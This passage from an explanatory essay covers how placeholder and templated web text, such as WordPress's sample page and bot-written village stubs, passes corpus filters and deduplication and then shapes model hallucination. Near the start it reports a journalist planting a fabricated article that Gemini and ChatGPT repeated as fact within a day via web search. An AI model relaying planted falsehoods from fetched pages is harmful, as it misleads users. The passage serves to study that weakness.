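Counts of visits by AI programs can be unreliable because any program can claim to be ChatGPT. In Search Engine Journal's *81.8% Of My 'AI Assistant' Traffic Was Fake*, the owner of a new site found that only six of 33 supposed visits by AI assistants were real. Yesilyurt's March count is more reliable than a raw log because Yesilyurt compared the visitors' network addresses with lists that OpenAI publishes. The figure of 72,000 fetches comes from Cloudflare, which hosts the site, and it is unclear whether anyone checked those fetches in the same way.

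### Fetching a page is not training on it

Even if all 72,000 fetches were real, they do not show that any model learned StateGlobe's numbers. When a chatbot looks something up, a program fetches a page and adds its text to the model's input along with the user's question. The model uses the text for that answer without changing its parameters. If the owner takes the page down, the chatbot soon loses access to it.

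Training takes much longer, often months from the crawl to the finished model. The model may then produce a number from the page without looking anything up, even if the page has since been deleted.

A false page can quickly affect chatbots' answers through live fetching alone. According to the newsletter The Donut (2026), the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent about 20 minutes writing an article that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, based on a championship that did not exist. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were repeating it as fact, while Anthropic's Claude reportedly was not fooled. A day is too short to build a corpus, train a model and release it, so the chatbots must have found the article by searching.

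OpenAI's ChatGPT-User fetches pages while ChatGPT is answering someone, and its GPTBot collects pages that OpenAI may use for training. In StateGlobe's first 12 hours, GPTBot made more than 29,000 requests. During a three-hour period that Yesilyurt logged in detail, GPTBot made over 5,200 requests and ChatGPT-User made one. ChatGPT-User made all of the 72,000 fetches reported in October.

OpenAI therefore probably has copies of many StateGlobe pages, but it is unknown whether they passed filtering and were used to train a model. One way to find out would be to ask a later model for the same numbers with web search switched off.

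Any copies from March would also lack a warning. Yesilyurt had put a notice on the homepage saying that AI had generated the site, but he encoded it to appear only in a browser because he did not want GPTBot to read it and discount the content. Cornelißen reports that the site now carries a notice, but any copies that a crawler saved earlier won't include it.

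## Removing it page by page: content extraction and filter rules

Corpus builders usually clean each page on its own before comparing pages with one another. They extract the main text, leaving out the boilerplate, and then use rules or a trained model to decide whether to keep it. These steps remove a lot of clutter, but they depend on where text sits and how it looks, so text about an invented company in the middle of a page can pass as easily as text about a real one.

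### Finding the main text

A web page arrives as HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display. An extraction program splits it into blocks, such as paragraphs, headings and menus, and chooses which to keep. Older programs use measurements that require no understanding of the words. Kohlschütter, Fankhauser and Nejdl described two of them in *Boilerplate Detection using Shallow Text Features* (2010):

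- Link density = words inside links ÷ all words in the block
- Text density = words in the block ÷ lines in the block, after wrapping the text at 80 characters

If a block has more than one line, the text density calculation ignores the last, which is usually only partly full.

A menu with the entries "Home", "About" and "Contact" has three words, all of them links, so its link density is 1 and its text density is 3. The Doohickey Company's history on the WordPress sample page has no links, so its link density is 0. Its 39 words wrap into three lines of 13, which gives a text density of 13. Articles typically have few links and long lines, so an extractor would keep this history for the same reasons it would keep a real one.

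Density measurements are quick to compute but often fail on unusual layouts, so some newer extractors use a small language model. *AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes one called MinerU-HTML. It strips out scripts and sidebars, then splits the page into blocks wherever a browser would start a new line, though it normally keeps a table or list whole. It also shortens long blocks, for example by cutting a paragraph to its first 200 characters. A model with 0.6 billion parameters then labels each block "main" or "other". The software restricts the model to these two labels, so it cannot add text of its own. Finally, the program extracts the blocks labelled "main" from a full copy of the page.

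Running the model on every page of Common Crawl would cost too much, so MinerU-HTML groups pages from the same site that share a layout, uses the model to label one page per group, and turns those labels into rules for the others. The model runs on only 0.4% of pages, and one label can affect thousands of pages. If the model labels a product description as main text, the rule keeps whatever is in that position on every page in the group, including a default value.

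In *Dripper*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested a closely related version of the tool against older extractors. They used WebMainBench, a set of 7,809 pages that they had people annotate, and WCEB, which combines several older test sets. They scored each extractor by F1, which is 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*), where precision (*P*) is the share of the extracted text that is correct and recall (*R*) is the share of the correct text that was extracted. The extracted text is compared with the correct text in runs of five words.

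| Extractor | WebMainBench | WCEB |
|---|---|---|
| Dripper | 0.878 | 0.816 |
| magic-html | 0.714 | 0.751 |
| Trafilatura | 0.640 | 0.783 |
| Resiliparse | 0.629 | 0.723 |
| BoilerPy3 | 0.544 | 0.622 |

Dripper leads on both, but its advantage over Trafilatura, the extractor used for FineWeb, is 24 points on WebMainBench and only three on the older pages. Liu and colleagues trained Dripper on their own definition of main text and built WebMainBench around the same definition, which may explain part of the larger gap. When GPT-5 did the labelling instead of Dripper's small model, it scored 0.902 on WebMainBench, so the small model is not far behind a much larger one.

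Under that definition, main text is what people wrote for the page and anything needed to understand it. Sidebars, copyright footers and automatically generated details such as timestamps do not count. A sample invoice in a tutorial would presumably count, because a person wrote it and the tutorial makes little sense without it. The annotators had no separate label for invented content.

Better extraction also produces slightly better models. Ma and colleagues processed the same two Common Crawl collections with MinerU-HTML and with Trafilatura, then filtered both versions identically. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 62 billion tokens from each version. Average accuracy on 13 tests was 50.82% with MinerU-HTML and 49.74% with Trafilatura. Liu and colleagues report identical scores for what they describe as a 1-billion-parameter model, so both results almost certainly come from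 the same experiment.

The same improvement may bring more specimen records into a corpus. Ma and colleagues measured how closely extracted code matched the original on 545 pages rich in formulas, code and tables. MinerU-HTML scored 0.91 out of 1 and Trafilatura 0.13. For tables, the scores were 0.74 and 0.34. Manuals often put their invented customers in code samples and tables, so the older tools must have mangled or lost many specimen records by accident. A better extractor might also preserve the heading that marks a record as an example. Neither paper measures which effect is larger.

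### Passing a sample page through C4's rules

Google researchers built C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from Common Crawl's April 2019 collection. It is old by the standards of the field, but later developers borrowed many of its rules, and they are simple enough to apply by hand. As Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) explain in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, they did the following:

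- kept only lines of at least three words that ended in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark
- removed lines containing the word "Javascript"
- dropped pages with fewer than five sentences
- dropped pages containing "lorem ipsum"
- dropped pages containing a curly bracket, which usually indicates program code
- dropped pages containing any word on a public list of obscene words
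- dropped pages unless a language detector was at least 99% sure that they were in English
- kept one copy of any three-sentence passage that occurred more than once

Only the "lorem ipsum" rule is aimed at placeholder text. The curly bracket rule also catches some of it, because many templating programs write an unfilled slot as a name in curly brackets. That rule would miss "[Your Name]" and the *Columbus Dispatch*'s WINNING_TEAM_MASCOT.

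The version of WordPress's sample page at CSIRO, with the miner from Kalgoorlie, shows how the rules work together. The table treats each paragraph as one line and gives the number of full stops, exclamation marks and question marks in each.

| Line | Last character | End marks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title, "Sample Page" | letter | 0 | removed |
| Explanation that this is an example page | colon | 3 | removed |
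| The miner's introduction | closing bracket | 4 | removed |
| "…or something like this:" | colon | 0 | removed |
| The Doohickey Company's history | full stop | 2 | kept |
| Advice to delete the page | exclamation mark | 2 | kept |

Two lines remain, containing four sentences in total. C4 requires at least five, so it removes the page. The other page-level rules would not have removed it, because the text is in English and has no curly brackets, obscenities or "lorem ipsum".

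The result depends on the order of the steps. The full page has 11 end marks, so it would pass if the program counted sentences before removing lines. Raffel and colleagues' list does not specify the order, but C4-style cleaning code on Hugging Face removes lines first and then counts sentences.

The page fails by only one sentence. C4 started from Common Crawl's plain-text version, which includes footers. A footer reading "All rights reserved." has three words and a full stop, so it would count as the fifth sentence and the page would pass. The filter would still remove the explanation that this is an example page, because it ends in a colon, but would keep the invented company history. The advice to a "new WordPress user" to delete the page would also remain, but it is a much weaker hint that the company does not exist.

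Small edits by site owners can have the same effect. Carleton College's *Getting Started* keeps the bike messenger and the Doohickey Company but adds a new paragraph after them about getting started with WordPress. Three full sentences in that paragraph, instead of the usual two, would be enough for the page to pass. The rewrite proposed in WordPress's tracker would also make it easier to pass, because the world traveller's introduction ends in a full stop. The line rule would keep the introduction's three sentences, and the page would need only two more.

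C4's rule against repeated passages would still reduce identical copies from different sites to one, but that copy would be enough to put the Doohickey Company in the corpus.

### A threshold for "lorem ipsum"

Some newer tools replace C4's simple test for "lorem ipsum" with a ratio. OpenDCAI's *LoremIpsumFilter* (2025), part of the documentation for a data-cleaning toolkit, gives this formula:

ratio = occurrences of "lorem ipsum" ÷ characters in the text

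The filter removes a text if the ratio exceeds a threshold, which is 3e-8 by default. In the documentation's example, the phrase occurs five times in 105 characters, so the ratio is about 0.048, more than a million times the threshold.

This threshold is far too low to let a long article mention the phrase once, as a ratio should. A text with one occurrence passes only if it has at least 33.3 million characters (1 ÷ 0.00000003), which is several million words. The documentation acknowledges that almost any text containing the phrase will fail, so in practice the filter has the same effect as C4's rule. *Filtering corpora using Quality*, a guide to another text-analysis tool, uses no ratio and rejects any text that contains the phrase.

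A higher threshold would make the ratio useful. At 0.001, a 6,000-character article on the history of typesetting could mention "lorem ipsum" four times and pass, with a ratio of about 0.0007. A page containing only filler would still fail if it repeated the phrase often enough. But a long passage of mock Latin may contain "lorem ipsum" only in its opening words, so a higher threshold would let some filler through.

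A filter for the phrase "lorem ipsum" is worth having because mock Latin is useless for teaching a model English. But it misses specimen records at any threshold, because they don't contain the phrase, so a filtered corpus can still contain many records of sample customers.

### Newer rules and trained filters

C4's line rule also removes good text, because headings, list items and table rows rarely end in a full stop. Some newer pipelines therefore check punctuation across the whole page. In an example for its data-cleaning toolkit NeMo Curator, NVIDIA sets a minimum of 80 words and rejects a page if more than 85% of its sentences lack an end mark. CSIRO's sample page has about 150 words. Even if each of its six lines counts as a sentence, only four (67%) lack an end mark. The page would pass both tests, with the invented company and the explanation intact.

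That is better than keeping the history alone, because a model would at least see the warning and the sample together. It also shows how a less strict rule can let in more placeholder text while preserving more of its context.

Other common rules measure average word length, the share of characters that are letters, or how much of a page is repeated lines. They catch strings of symbols and broken pages. A specimen record usually passes because it has the same word lengths and punctuation as a real one.

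Trained quality classifiers replace hand-written thresholds with a score from a model that has learned from examples. The FineWeb-Edu classifier, for instance, rates a page's educational value from 0 to 5, and developers keep the pages above a chosen score. This is a sensible way to find explanatory text, but it does little to remove sample records in manuals and tutorials, because a page that teaches people how to format a customer record deserves a good score even though the customer is invented.

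Line-level filters can remove part of a page and keep the rest. The pipeline for TxT360, a corpus on Hugging Face, has a separate line-level filtering stage for its 99 Common Crawl collections. ProX goes further by using a small language model to write editing commands, such as one to remove lines 0 to 74, which a program then carries out.

These models also make mistakes. In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) show ProX deleting an entire page about Presidio County, Texas, and leaving a database error message unchanged. They chose these cases to illustrate a rival system's failures, so the examples don't show how often such mistakes occur.

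Their own system, ReScraper, uses one model with 0.6 billion parameters for both extraction and cleaning. The model reads all the visible text as numbered lines, lists the lines outside the main text, and then keeps, edits, deletes or rewrites the rest. It learned these choices from three other models, including Dripper and Qwen3.8-27B, a Chinese open model that followed written instructions on what to delete.

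Those instructions cover spam, gibberish, login forms, error pages and pure advertising, but do not mention placeholder text or invented examples. They also treat telephone numbers and postal addresses as clutter. Following them would remove the contact details of real businesses and some invented customers, but leave their names and any story about them.

One worked example in the instructions is a product page for a bearing, with a table of measurements and a final heading, "Sample Image", with nothing under it. The example gives the unchanged page as the correct answer, so it presented Qwen with an unfilled slot as part of a clean page. One heading among seven worked examples probably had little influence, but it shows that people who write cleaning instructions can overlook placeholders too.

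Rewriting is a greater concern. Qwen judged a listing for a second-hand book worthless, but the page scored 1.09 on the FineWeb-Edu scale, just above the 1.0 needed to rescue it. ReScraper turned the listing into readable text and kept every field. The rewriting instructions forbid adding facts and require the model to preserve names, numbers and dates. These rules work well for a real book, but if the listing were a specimen, rewriting would make the invented values read more naturally and might remove the awkward layout that showed they were invented.

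Yu and colleagues did mention placeholders in two prompts for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which they used to evaluate different filters. In one, they asked which pages belonged in a training corpus and listed "placeholder pages" among those to remove. In the other, they asked the same about the text that each cleaning method had kept, and listed "placeholder text". They did not use the answers to build the corpus. Adding the same words to the cleaning instructions would take little work, and a model that recognized the WordPress page as a placeholder would probably remove it. It would still have trouble identifying a realistic, unlabeled sample customer.

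### What the filters throw away by mistake

Stricter rules would catch more placeholder text, but they would also remove more good text. C4's list of obscene words is the best-documented case. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), an audit of C4, compared versions built with and without the list. The list removed about 30 million pages and 42 billion tokens, leaving 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens.

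The auditors sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into groups by vocabulary. Only 31% were in groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation and pages in dialects associated with minority groups, such as African American English, were especially likely to be removed. In a sample of 50 removed pages with the words "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual.

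The totals also show that the removed pages were long, averaging about 1,400 tokens against about 430 for the pages that stayed. A rule that drops a whole page for one word would be expected to remove longer pages more often, because they have more chances to contain it. The rules for curly brackets and "lorem ipsum" have the same weakness. One bracket can remove a long programming tutorial, while a short page with an invented company history has few chances to break a rule.

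The audit calls the "lorem ipsum" filter relatively straightforward and did not measure how many good pages the rule removed. The number is probably small, since few people write about the phrase.

More recent evidence suggests that other rules also drop many useful pages. Yu and colleagues applied several common rules to 5,000 pages and compared the results with gpt-oss-120b's judgements. Depending on the rule, the model classified 31% to 65% of the dropped pages as worth keeping. These figures depend on one model's judgements, but they are high enough that a somewhat stricter judge would still find many errors.

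Yu and colleagues also trained models on each method's output from the same 18 million pages. They used 8.2 billion tokens for a model with 400 million parameters, 28.8 billion tokens for one with 1.4 billion parameters and 55.9 billion tokens for one with 2.8 billion parameters. The scores below are averages over 22 tests, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. RefinedWeb is an earlier web corpus from the Technology Innovation Institute.

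| Cleaning method | Tokens left | 400M model | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7 billion | 0.133 | 0.225 | 0.280 |
| C4 rules | 5.1 billion | 0.137 | 0.214 | 0.241 |
| FineWeb rules | 5.2 billion | 0.147 | 0.230 | 0.279 |
| RefinedWeb rules | 7.0 billion | 0.126 | 0.253 | 0.301 |
| ProX | 11.8 billion | 0.143 | 0.234 | 0.297 |
| ReScraper | 7.4 billion | 0.153 | 0.273 | 0.318 |

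ReScraper scored highest at every model size. C4's rules did worse than no cleaning for the two larger models. However, they left so little text that the largest model had to go through it about 11 times, compared with about three times for the uncleaned text, so the result does not show that the removed text was better than the text that was kept. Strict rules would probably do better with a much larger crawl, because the developer would not need to repeat the text so often.

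The tests cover skills such as reading comprehension, reasoning and general knowledge, and none are designed to check whether a model invents records. A developer who chooses filters by test scores has good reason to relax rules like C4's, but would not notice if the change let in thousands of sample customer records.

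## Finding templates by their repetition across pages

A filter that processes one page at a time cannot identify which words came from a template. Hotel pages on TripAdvisor, for example, typically include a question about airport shuttles. *MFAQ* (2021), a paper on a collection of such questions and answers, notes that only the hotel's name changes. Each page looks like ordinary writing on its own, but comparing two of them shows which words are fixed and where the name is inserted.

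### Repetition within a site

Search engine researchers studied templates long before today's language models, because repeated text caused their programs to misjudge what a page contained. Gibson, Punera and Tomkins (2005) argued in *The Volume and Evolution of Web Page Templates* that rules applied to one page at a time can remove some menus and banners. But they considered it "essentially impossible" to detect templated paragraphs in the middle of a page without looking at other pages.

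One of their programs takes 200 pages from a site, removes the HTML and slides a 32-character window along the text. It keeps every fragment that occurs at least ten times and joins neighbouring fragments into longer passages. A faster version uses a fixed formula to compute a number, called a hash, from each fragment. It counts only fragments whose hash is divisible by a chosen number, such as 40. Identical fragments have the same hash, so a fragment counted on one page is counted on every page where it appears. This version was about 20 times faster and found a similar amount of template text.

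Gibson and colleagues estimated that templates made up 40–50% of all bytes on the web. For text alone, they found an average of 53%, with 66% on catalogue sites and 12% on news sites. These figures are over 20 years old and come from 109 sites, only five of them news sites. The sample left out sites with fewer than 200 pages. Most of the repeated text was boilerplate, such as headers and footers, so the figures are little help in estimating how many pages had a template for their main text.

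Comparing pages within a site would also miss WordPress's sample page, which normally occurs once per site. Of the roughly 3,000 distinct template fragments that Gibson and colleagues found, only three occurred on more than one site. One was part of an error message and another was a notice that a page had moved. Their study covered so few sites that it could easily have missed a default page that one owner in several hundred forgets to delete. Finding such a page requires comparing pages across the whole crawl.

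### MinHash and a worked example

Ten billion pages form about 50 billion billion pairs, too many to compare one by one. Most corpus builders therefore use MinHash, a 1997 method that finds likely near-duplicates without comparing every pair.

The program first breaks each page into shingles, which are overlapping runs of, say, five words. A page of *n* words then has *n* − 4 shingles. The Jaccard similarity of two pages, *s*, is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles across both pages.

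The program then hashes every shingle on a page and keeps only the smallest result. Any shingle from the two pages is equally likely to have the smallest hash, and the two minimums agree only if that shingle is on both pages. The probability that they agree is therefore *s*. Repeating this with many hash formulas gives each page a short list of numbers, which the program divides into *b* bands of *r* numbers. Two pages match if all *r* numbers agree in at least one band. The probability of a match is

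1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) confirm that FineWeb uses five-word shingles and 14 bands of eight hashes. They chose these settings to catch pages that are at least 75% similar.

Suppose two pages come from the same template and differ in five widely spaced one-word slots. Each slot affects the five shingles that contain it, so 25 shingles on each page are different. A 200-word page has 196 shingles, which leaves 171 in common out of 221 distinct shingles across the two pages. Shorter pages with the same slots share much less text, so those 25 differences make up a larger fraction of each page.

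| Words per page | Shared shingles | All shingles | Similarity | Chance that the pair matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 171 | 221 | 0.77 | 85% |
| 60 | 31 | 81 | 0.38 | 0.6% |
| 40 | 11 | 61 | 0.18 | 0.0016% |

MinHash works well on long pages with few slots but almost never matches short stubs. A page needs about 35 words per slot to reach a similarity of 0.75, and stubs often have a slot every few words.

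FineWeb would drop the 40-word stub before this step, because it also applies an older rule that removes pages of up to 50 words. The 60-word stub would pass that rule, and MinHash would probably miss it too.

Templates usually produce far more than two pages, which raises each page's chance of matching another, but only up to a limit. If the pages share only the template's wording, a page can match another only when all eight numbers in some band come from that wording. For a 60-word stub, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − (31/56)^8)^14, or about 12%, no matter how many similar stubs there are. FineWeb also links matches into groups, so if A and B each match C, all three belong to one group, and the program keeps one page from the group at random. Even so, about 88% of an enormous batch of these stubs would stay in the corpus on average. For the 200-word pages, the probability is 99.7%,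 so MinHash would remove nearly all of them. Real stubs also share some values, such as the name of a province, so MinHash would remove more of them.

Using more hashes does not solve the problem. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes using 450 bands of 20 hashes. This raises the chance of matching the two 200-word pages to 93%, but lowers it for the 60-word stubs to about 0.0002%, because a sharper cutoff more reliably excludes pairs far below it. Shorter shingles would help more. With three-word shingles and FineWeb's bands, the two 60-word stubs would match about 18% of the time. But unrelated pages also share many more three-word phrases than five-word ones.

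### How far to compare

Removing more duplicates does not always produce a better corpus. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicate pages across all 96 of FineWeb's Common Crawl collections. This cut up to 90% of the text in the oldest collections, but models trained on the result were hardly better than models trained on the data before deduplication.

To find out why, they took a collection from 2013 and trained one model on the 10% that had survived and another on the removed text, after removing duplicates within it. The model trained on the removed text did better. The surviving pages had more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted text, probably because good pages stay online for years and Common Crawl saves them repeatedly, while many junk pages appear only once.

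They therefore removed duplicates only within each collection, which left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models. But a page that Common Crawl saved in all 96 collections can appear in the corpus 96 times. A forgotten sample page could easily be repeated this way, since nobody updates it.

Penedo and colleagues also tried a step close to a template detector. They removed repeated three-line passages from this corpus, treating every number as 0 when comparing passages so that those differing only in a price or a population would match. This removed 80.9% of the tokens, and the model trained on the remaining text was worse. This result is a reason not to use the step on a whole crawl, but it does not show that templated text is useful, because much of the removed text was probably ordinary pages saved several times.

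### Removing repeated passages

Some methods delete repeated passages instead of whole pages. They usually use a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Identical passages are next to each other in the list, so a program can find them quickly.

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) tested both approaches on C4. Removing near-duplicate pages cut the corpus from 364.9 million pages to 350.5 million, and from 177.3 billion tokens to 173.7 billion. The removed pages averaged about 250 tokens, roughly half the average for the corpus. Removing repeated passages instead left 165.4 billion tokens, a cut more than three times as large. Models trained on either version repeated memorised text about a tenth as often as models trained on the original corpus.

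Deleting passages can remove a template's fixed wording but leave the text that fills its slots, as with the miner on CSIRO's sample page. *Olmo 3* describes a program that can remove both. It finds passages of at least 500 bytes, or roughly 80 words, that occur more than once. If a stretch of text begins and ends with such passages, and they cover at least 80% of it, the program deletes the whole stretch, including the unique fragments in between.

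But this works only when the fixed parts are long. In the 200-word example, five evenly spaced slots divide the page into fixed parts of about 32 words, or around 200 bytes each. None of them reaches 500 bytes, so this step would leave the page unchanged.

Olmo 3's developers used it as the last of three steps. Removing exact copies eliminated about two-thirds of the pages that had passed the filters, leaving 12.7 billion, and MinHash then removed 24% of those. To make the MinHash step manageable, they split the pages into 32 parts and processed each part separately. This step never compared pages in different parts, so a page from a widely used template could remain in every part.

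### Comparing meaning instead of wording

Some newer methods compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a text's meaning. Two pages about the same subject should have similar embeddings even if they share few five-word runs.

SemDeDup, from 2023, is the best-known example. According to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024), it computed an embedding for each C4 page with a small language model of 125 million parameters. It then divided the pages into clusters and compared pages only within each cluster, which saved time, as *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) explains. It compared pages by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, and removed one of two pages if their similarity was above a threshold.

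*D4* (2023) applies MinHash and SemDeDup, then clusters the remaining pages again and removes those most typical of their cluster. Skipping the second clustering made the trained models significantly worse. The first clustering contained very dense groups, made up mostly of duplicates, which SemDeDup removed. Templated pages could well form such groups, although the experiment did not separate them from other duplicates.

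The most direct evidence about templates comes from *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which describes a large English corpus built at the Chinese company Meituan. MinHash reduced the corpus from 23.29 billion pages to 7.97 billion. The researchers then compared embeddings and found two main kinds of duplicate that MinHash had missed: pages that Common Crawl had saved again after small changes, and templated pages, such as tax rates for different jurisdictions, salary calculators for each US state and reference sheets for colour codes. Some groups contained hundreds of thousands of pages. Removing both kinds cut another 19.4% of the pages, leaving 6.42 billion.

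This supports the worked example, since large batches of templated pages had survived MinHash in a real corpus. However, Li and colleagues do not report how much of the 19.4% was templated. They had also lowered the minimum length from 50 words to 25 to keep short factual texts, which would let in more stubs, including the 40-word one.

Embedding methods also make many mistakes. Li and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge pairs of pages and found that 37.5% of pairs with a similarity of 0.99 or more were not duplicates, and neither were 85% of pairs between 0.90 and 0.92. They therefore stopped removing pages because of a single match. A match of 0.99 or more now counts for eight points, a match between 0.90 and 0.92 counts for two, and the program treats a page as redundant only if it has at least ten points. This reduced the two error rates to 28% and 44%. The scoring system also suits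 templates, because a page from a large batch has many close matches.

Removing correctly matched pages can still delete true figures, as with the Pangasinan articles on the country's regions. Li and colleagues call the tax pages semantically equivalent, but each page may give a different, correct rate. Removing them clearly helps only if the rates are invented or are default values, and an embedding does not show whether they are.

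Li and colleagues also trained models with 3 billion parameters and found that leaving out the embedding step lowered their test scores. They attribute this to templated text, but the step also removed pages that had been saved twice, so the comparison cannot show how much of the benefit came from removing templates.

*ManufactuBERT* (2025) reports an even larger cut in a smaller project, which selected pages about manufacturing from FineWeb and then removed about 80% of them with MinHash and SemDeDup. Many of the removed pages were probably repeats from different collections, since FineWeb's makers had compared pages only within each collection.

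### What audits find in finished corpora

In *What's in My Big Data?* (2024), Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues counted duplicates and frequent phrases and measured document lengths in ten corpora. About half of the documents in RedPajama, an open corpus from 2023, were exact duplicates. So were over 60% of those in The Pile, another open corpus, though its makers had deliberately included some sources more than once.

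The most common duplicates were often templates or boilerplate.

| Corpus | Most frequent duplicate | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | A notice beginning "In order to login you must be registered" | 1.8 million |
| LAION-2B-en (image captions) | "Front Cover" | 1 million |
| RedPajama | A plant record "Published in null" | 213,900 |
| The Pile | A settings file with "xcode" as its author | 3,800 |

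The plant record is an example of an empty slot that got into a training corpus. It has the heading of a scientific entry and cites the International Plant Names Index, but it has "null", which programs write when a value is missing, in place of the publication. All 213,900 copies are identical, so they cannot each name a different plant. A model trained on them would repeatedly see the format of a botanical record with almost no botanical information.

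C4 had no exact duplicates, but Elazar and colleagues found templates in it by looking at document lengths. In a large corpus, the number of documents should change smoothly from one length to the next, so a sudden peak suggests that a program generated many documents of the same length. One such group came from a website for looking up who owns a phone number, which had a page for each number. The phone numbers are presumably all the same length, so replacing one with another does not change the length of the page.

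This method takes little compute, but it misses templates whose slots hold names of different lengths. It also picks up unrelated patterns. For example, nearly 1% of The Pile's documents were exactly 8,194 characters long because they came from a set of mathematics problems cut to that length.

Blog boilerplate was also common. The phrase "You can follow any responses to this entry through" occurred about 784,000 times in C4, despite the rule against repeated three-sentence passages. The phrase is part of a single sentence, so it can remain in the dataset whenever the sentences around it differ.

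All ten corpora date from 2023 or earlier, and current methods would remove most of the exact copies. The phone number pages better indicate what might remain in newer corpora, because exact deduplication doesn't remove them and MinHash catches them only if the template has enough fixed text. *CuraWeb*'s tax and salary pages suggest that the problem still existed in 2026.

### Template text in a model's vocabulary

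Repeated text can also leave traces in a model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Developers usually build one by starting with single bytes and repeatedly joining the most common pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text. A long, strange token is therefore a sign that the sample contained the same string many times.

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) searched for tokens that are in a model's vocabulary but rarely or never appeared in its training data. It identified tokens whose internal representations resembled those of unused ones, then checked whether the model could repeat them. Such tokens waste space in the vocabulary and can cause garbled output.

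In the permanent vocabulary of the coding model StarCoder2, Land and Bartolo found several long tokens made from a misspelled "lorem ipsum" without spaces, beginning "Loremipumdolorsitamet". The developers had published the tokenizer's training data, so the researchers could trace these tokens to one document. The document repeated the mock Latin many times as a variable name, to show how long names can be in the programming language Java.

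Other odd tokens look like pieces of web page templates, but their origin is less certain. GPT-2's vocabulary includes "InstoreAndOnline", which resembles a label from a shopping site, and "embedreportprint", which could be three links that lost the spaces between them. Land and Bartolo list both but don't trace their origins. Google's Gemma has tokens for "stock photos" in several languages, and GPT-4o has some that apparently come from Chinese advertisements, including one for a lottery app.

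These tokens show which strings were frequent when the developers built the tokenizer, not what the model learned later. Land and Bartolo found them because the models had seen so little of them in training. They suggest limiting how much any one document can contribute to the count. This limit would have kept the Java example out of StarCoder2's vocabulary, but it would not exclude a phrase that a template had put on a million separate pages.

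## What a language model learns from template text

Templated pages that get past the filters contain fixed wording and slots whose values change from page to page. A model learns the fixed wording much faster than the values. Because the wording is the same on every page, the model soon predicts it almost perfectly. If a subject was not in the training data, the rest of its page gives little clue to the values in its slots. The model still assigns a probability to every possible value, and those probabilities determine what it writes when someone asks about a subject it knows nothing about.

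### An invented village

Suppose a bot writes village stubs that end with "At the 2006 census, its population was" and a number. The model's penalty for each token is −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. If the model gives each of 20 fixed words a probability of 0.999, the penalty is about 0.0014 bits per word, or 0.03 bits in total.

The slot costs far more. Say that whoever compiled the data typed 100 wherever the census had no figure, and that 30% of the stubs hold this default. The other 70% hold the 7,000 values from 101 to 7,100 in equal shares, so each of these has a probability of 0.7 ÷ 7,000, or one in 10,000. For a village outside its training data, the model can do no better than to assign exactly these probabilities. Its average penalty is then

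0.3 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.3) + 0.7 × log₂(10,000) ≈ 0.5 + 9.3 = 9.8 bits

This figure, called the entropy of the slot, measures how uncertain the value is. It is over 300 times the figure for the fixed wording, and training on more villages does not reduce it. The model can do better only on villages whose values it has memorised.

What the model writes depends on how the software chooses from these probabilities. If the software always takes the most likely value, the model gives every unseen village a population of 100. If it samples, picking values at random in proportion to their probabilities, the model writes 100 for 30% of unseen villages and a precise number, such as 4,317, for the other 70%. The precise number is almost always wrong. If real populations are spread evenly over the 7,000 values, it is right once in 7,000 attempts.

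Developers can also lower a setting called temperature, which makes likely values even more likely. At a temperature of 0.7, the software raises each probability to the power of 1 ÷ 0.7 and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model chose the entire number in one step, it would write 100 for 93% of unseen villages.

A user who asks about several villages might notice that the model gives each one a population of exactly 100. A sampled number is more convincing, but asking again would probably produce a different one, as Kalai found when he asked a model for his birthday.

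The default can be a phrase instead of a number. If 30% of the stubs said "its population was not reported", much like the one for Bonkuy-e Dangzalu, the same arithmetic would make that honest statement the most likely output for an unseen village. The person who writes the bot's rule for missing values therefore also influences the model's default.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) provides experimental evidence for this kind of fallback in fine-tuning. Researchers fine-tuned several copies of a model, varying only how they trained each copy on questions that were unfamiliar to it. As the test questions became less familiar, each copy's answers moved towards the overall mix of answers in its own unfamiliar training examples, so those examples must have caused the difference between the copies.

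### A lower bound on hallucination

The village example has a default in its data, but a model can invent values even if every training page is correct. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a minimum rate at which this happens. With a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ *M* − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √*n*

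- *n* is the number of training documents.
- *M* is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by *n*.
- Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities are from real frequencies. If a calibrated model produces each of a group of statements with a probability of one in a million, those statements also have an average frequency of one in a million in real text.
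- The third term is tiny when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, as they do for references, where anyone can make up endless plausible titles.
- The last term is 0.007 for a million documents and shrinks as the corpus grows.

*M* estimates how much is missing from the model's training data, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. It is not the share of facts that the model gets wrong because they appeared only once. If 80 of 100 randomly chosen documents each describe a village that none of the others mention, there must be many more villages, and about 80% of further documents will probably describe new ones. A calibrated model assigns some probability to these unseen facts, but it cannot distinguish them from the far more numerous falsehoods, so most of that probability goes to false statements.

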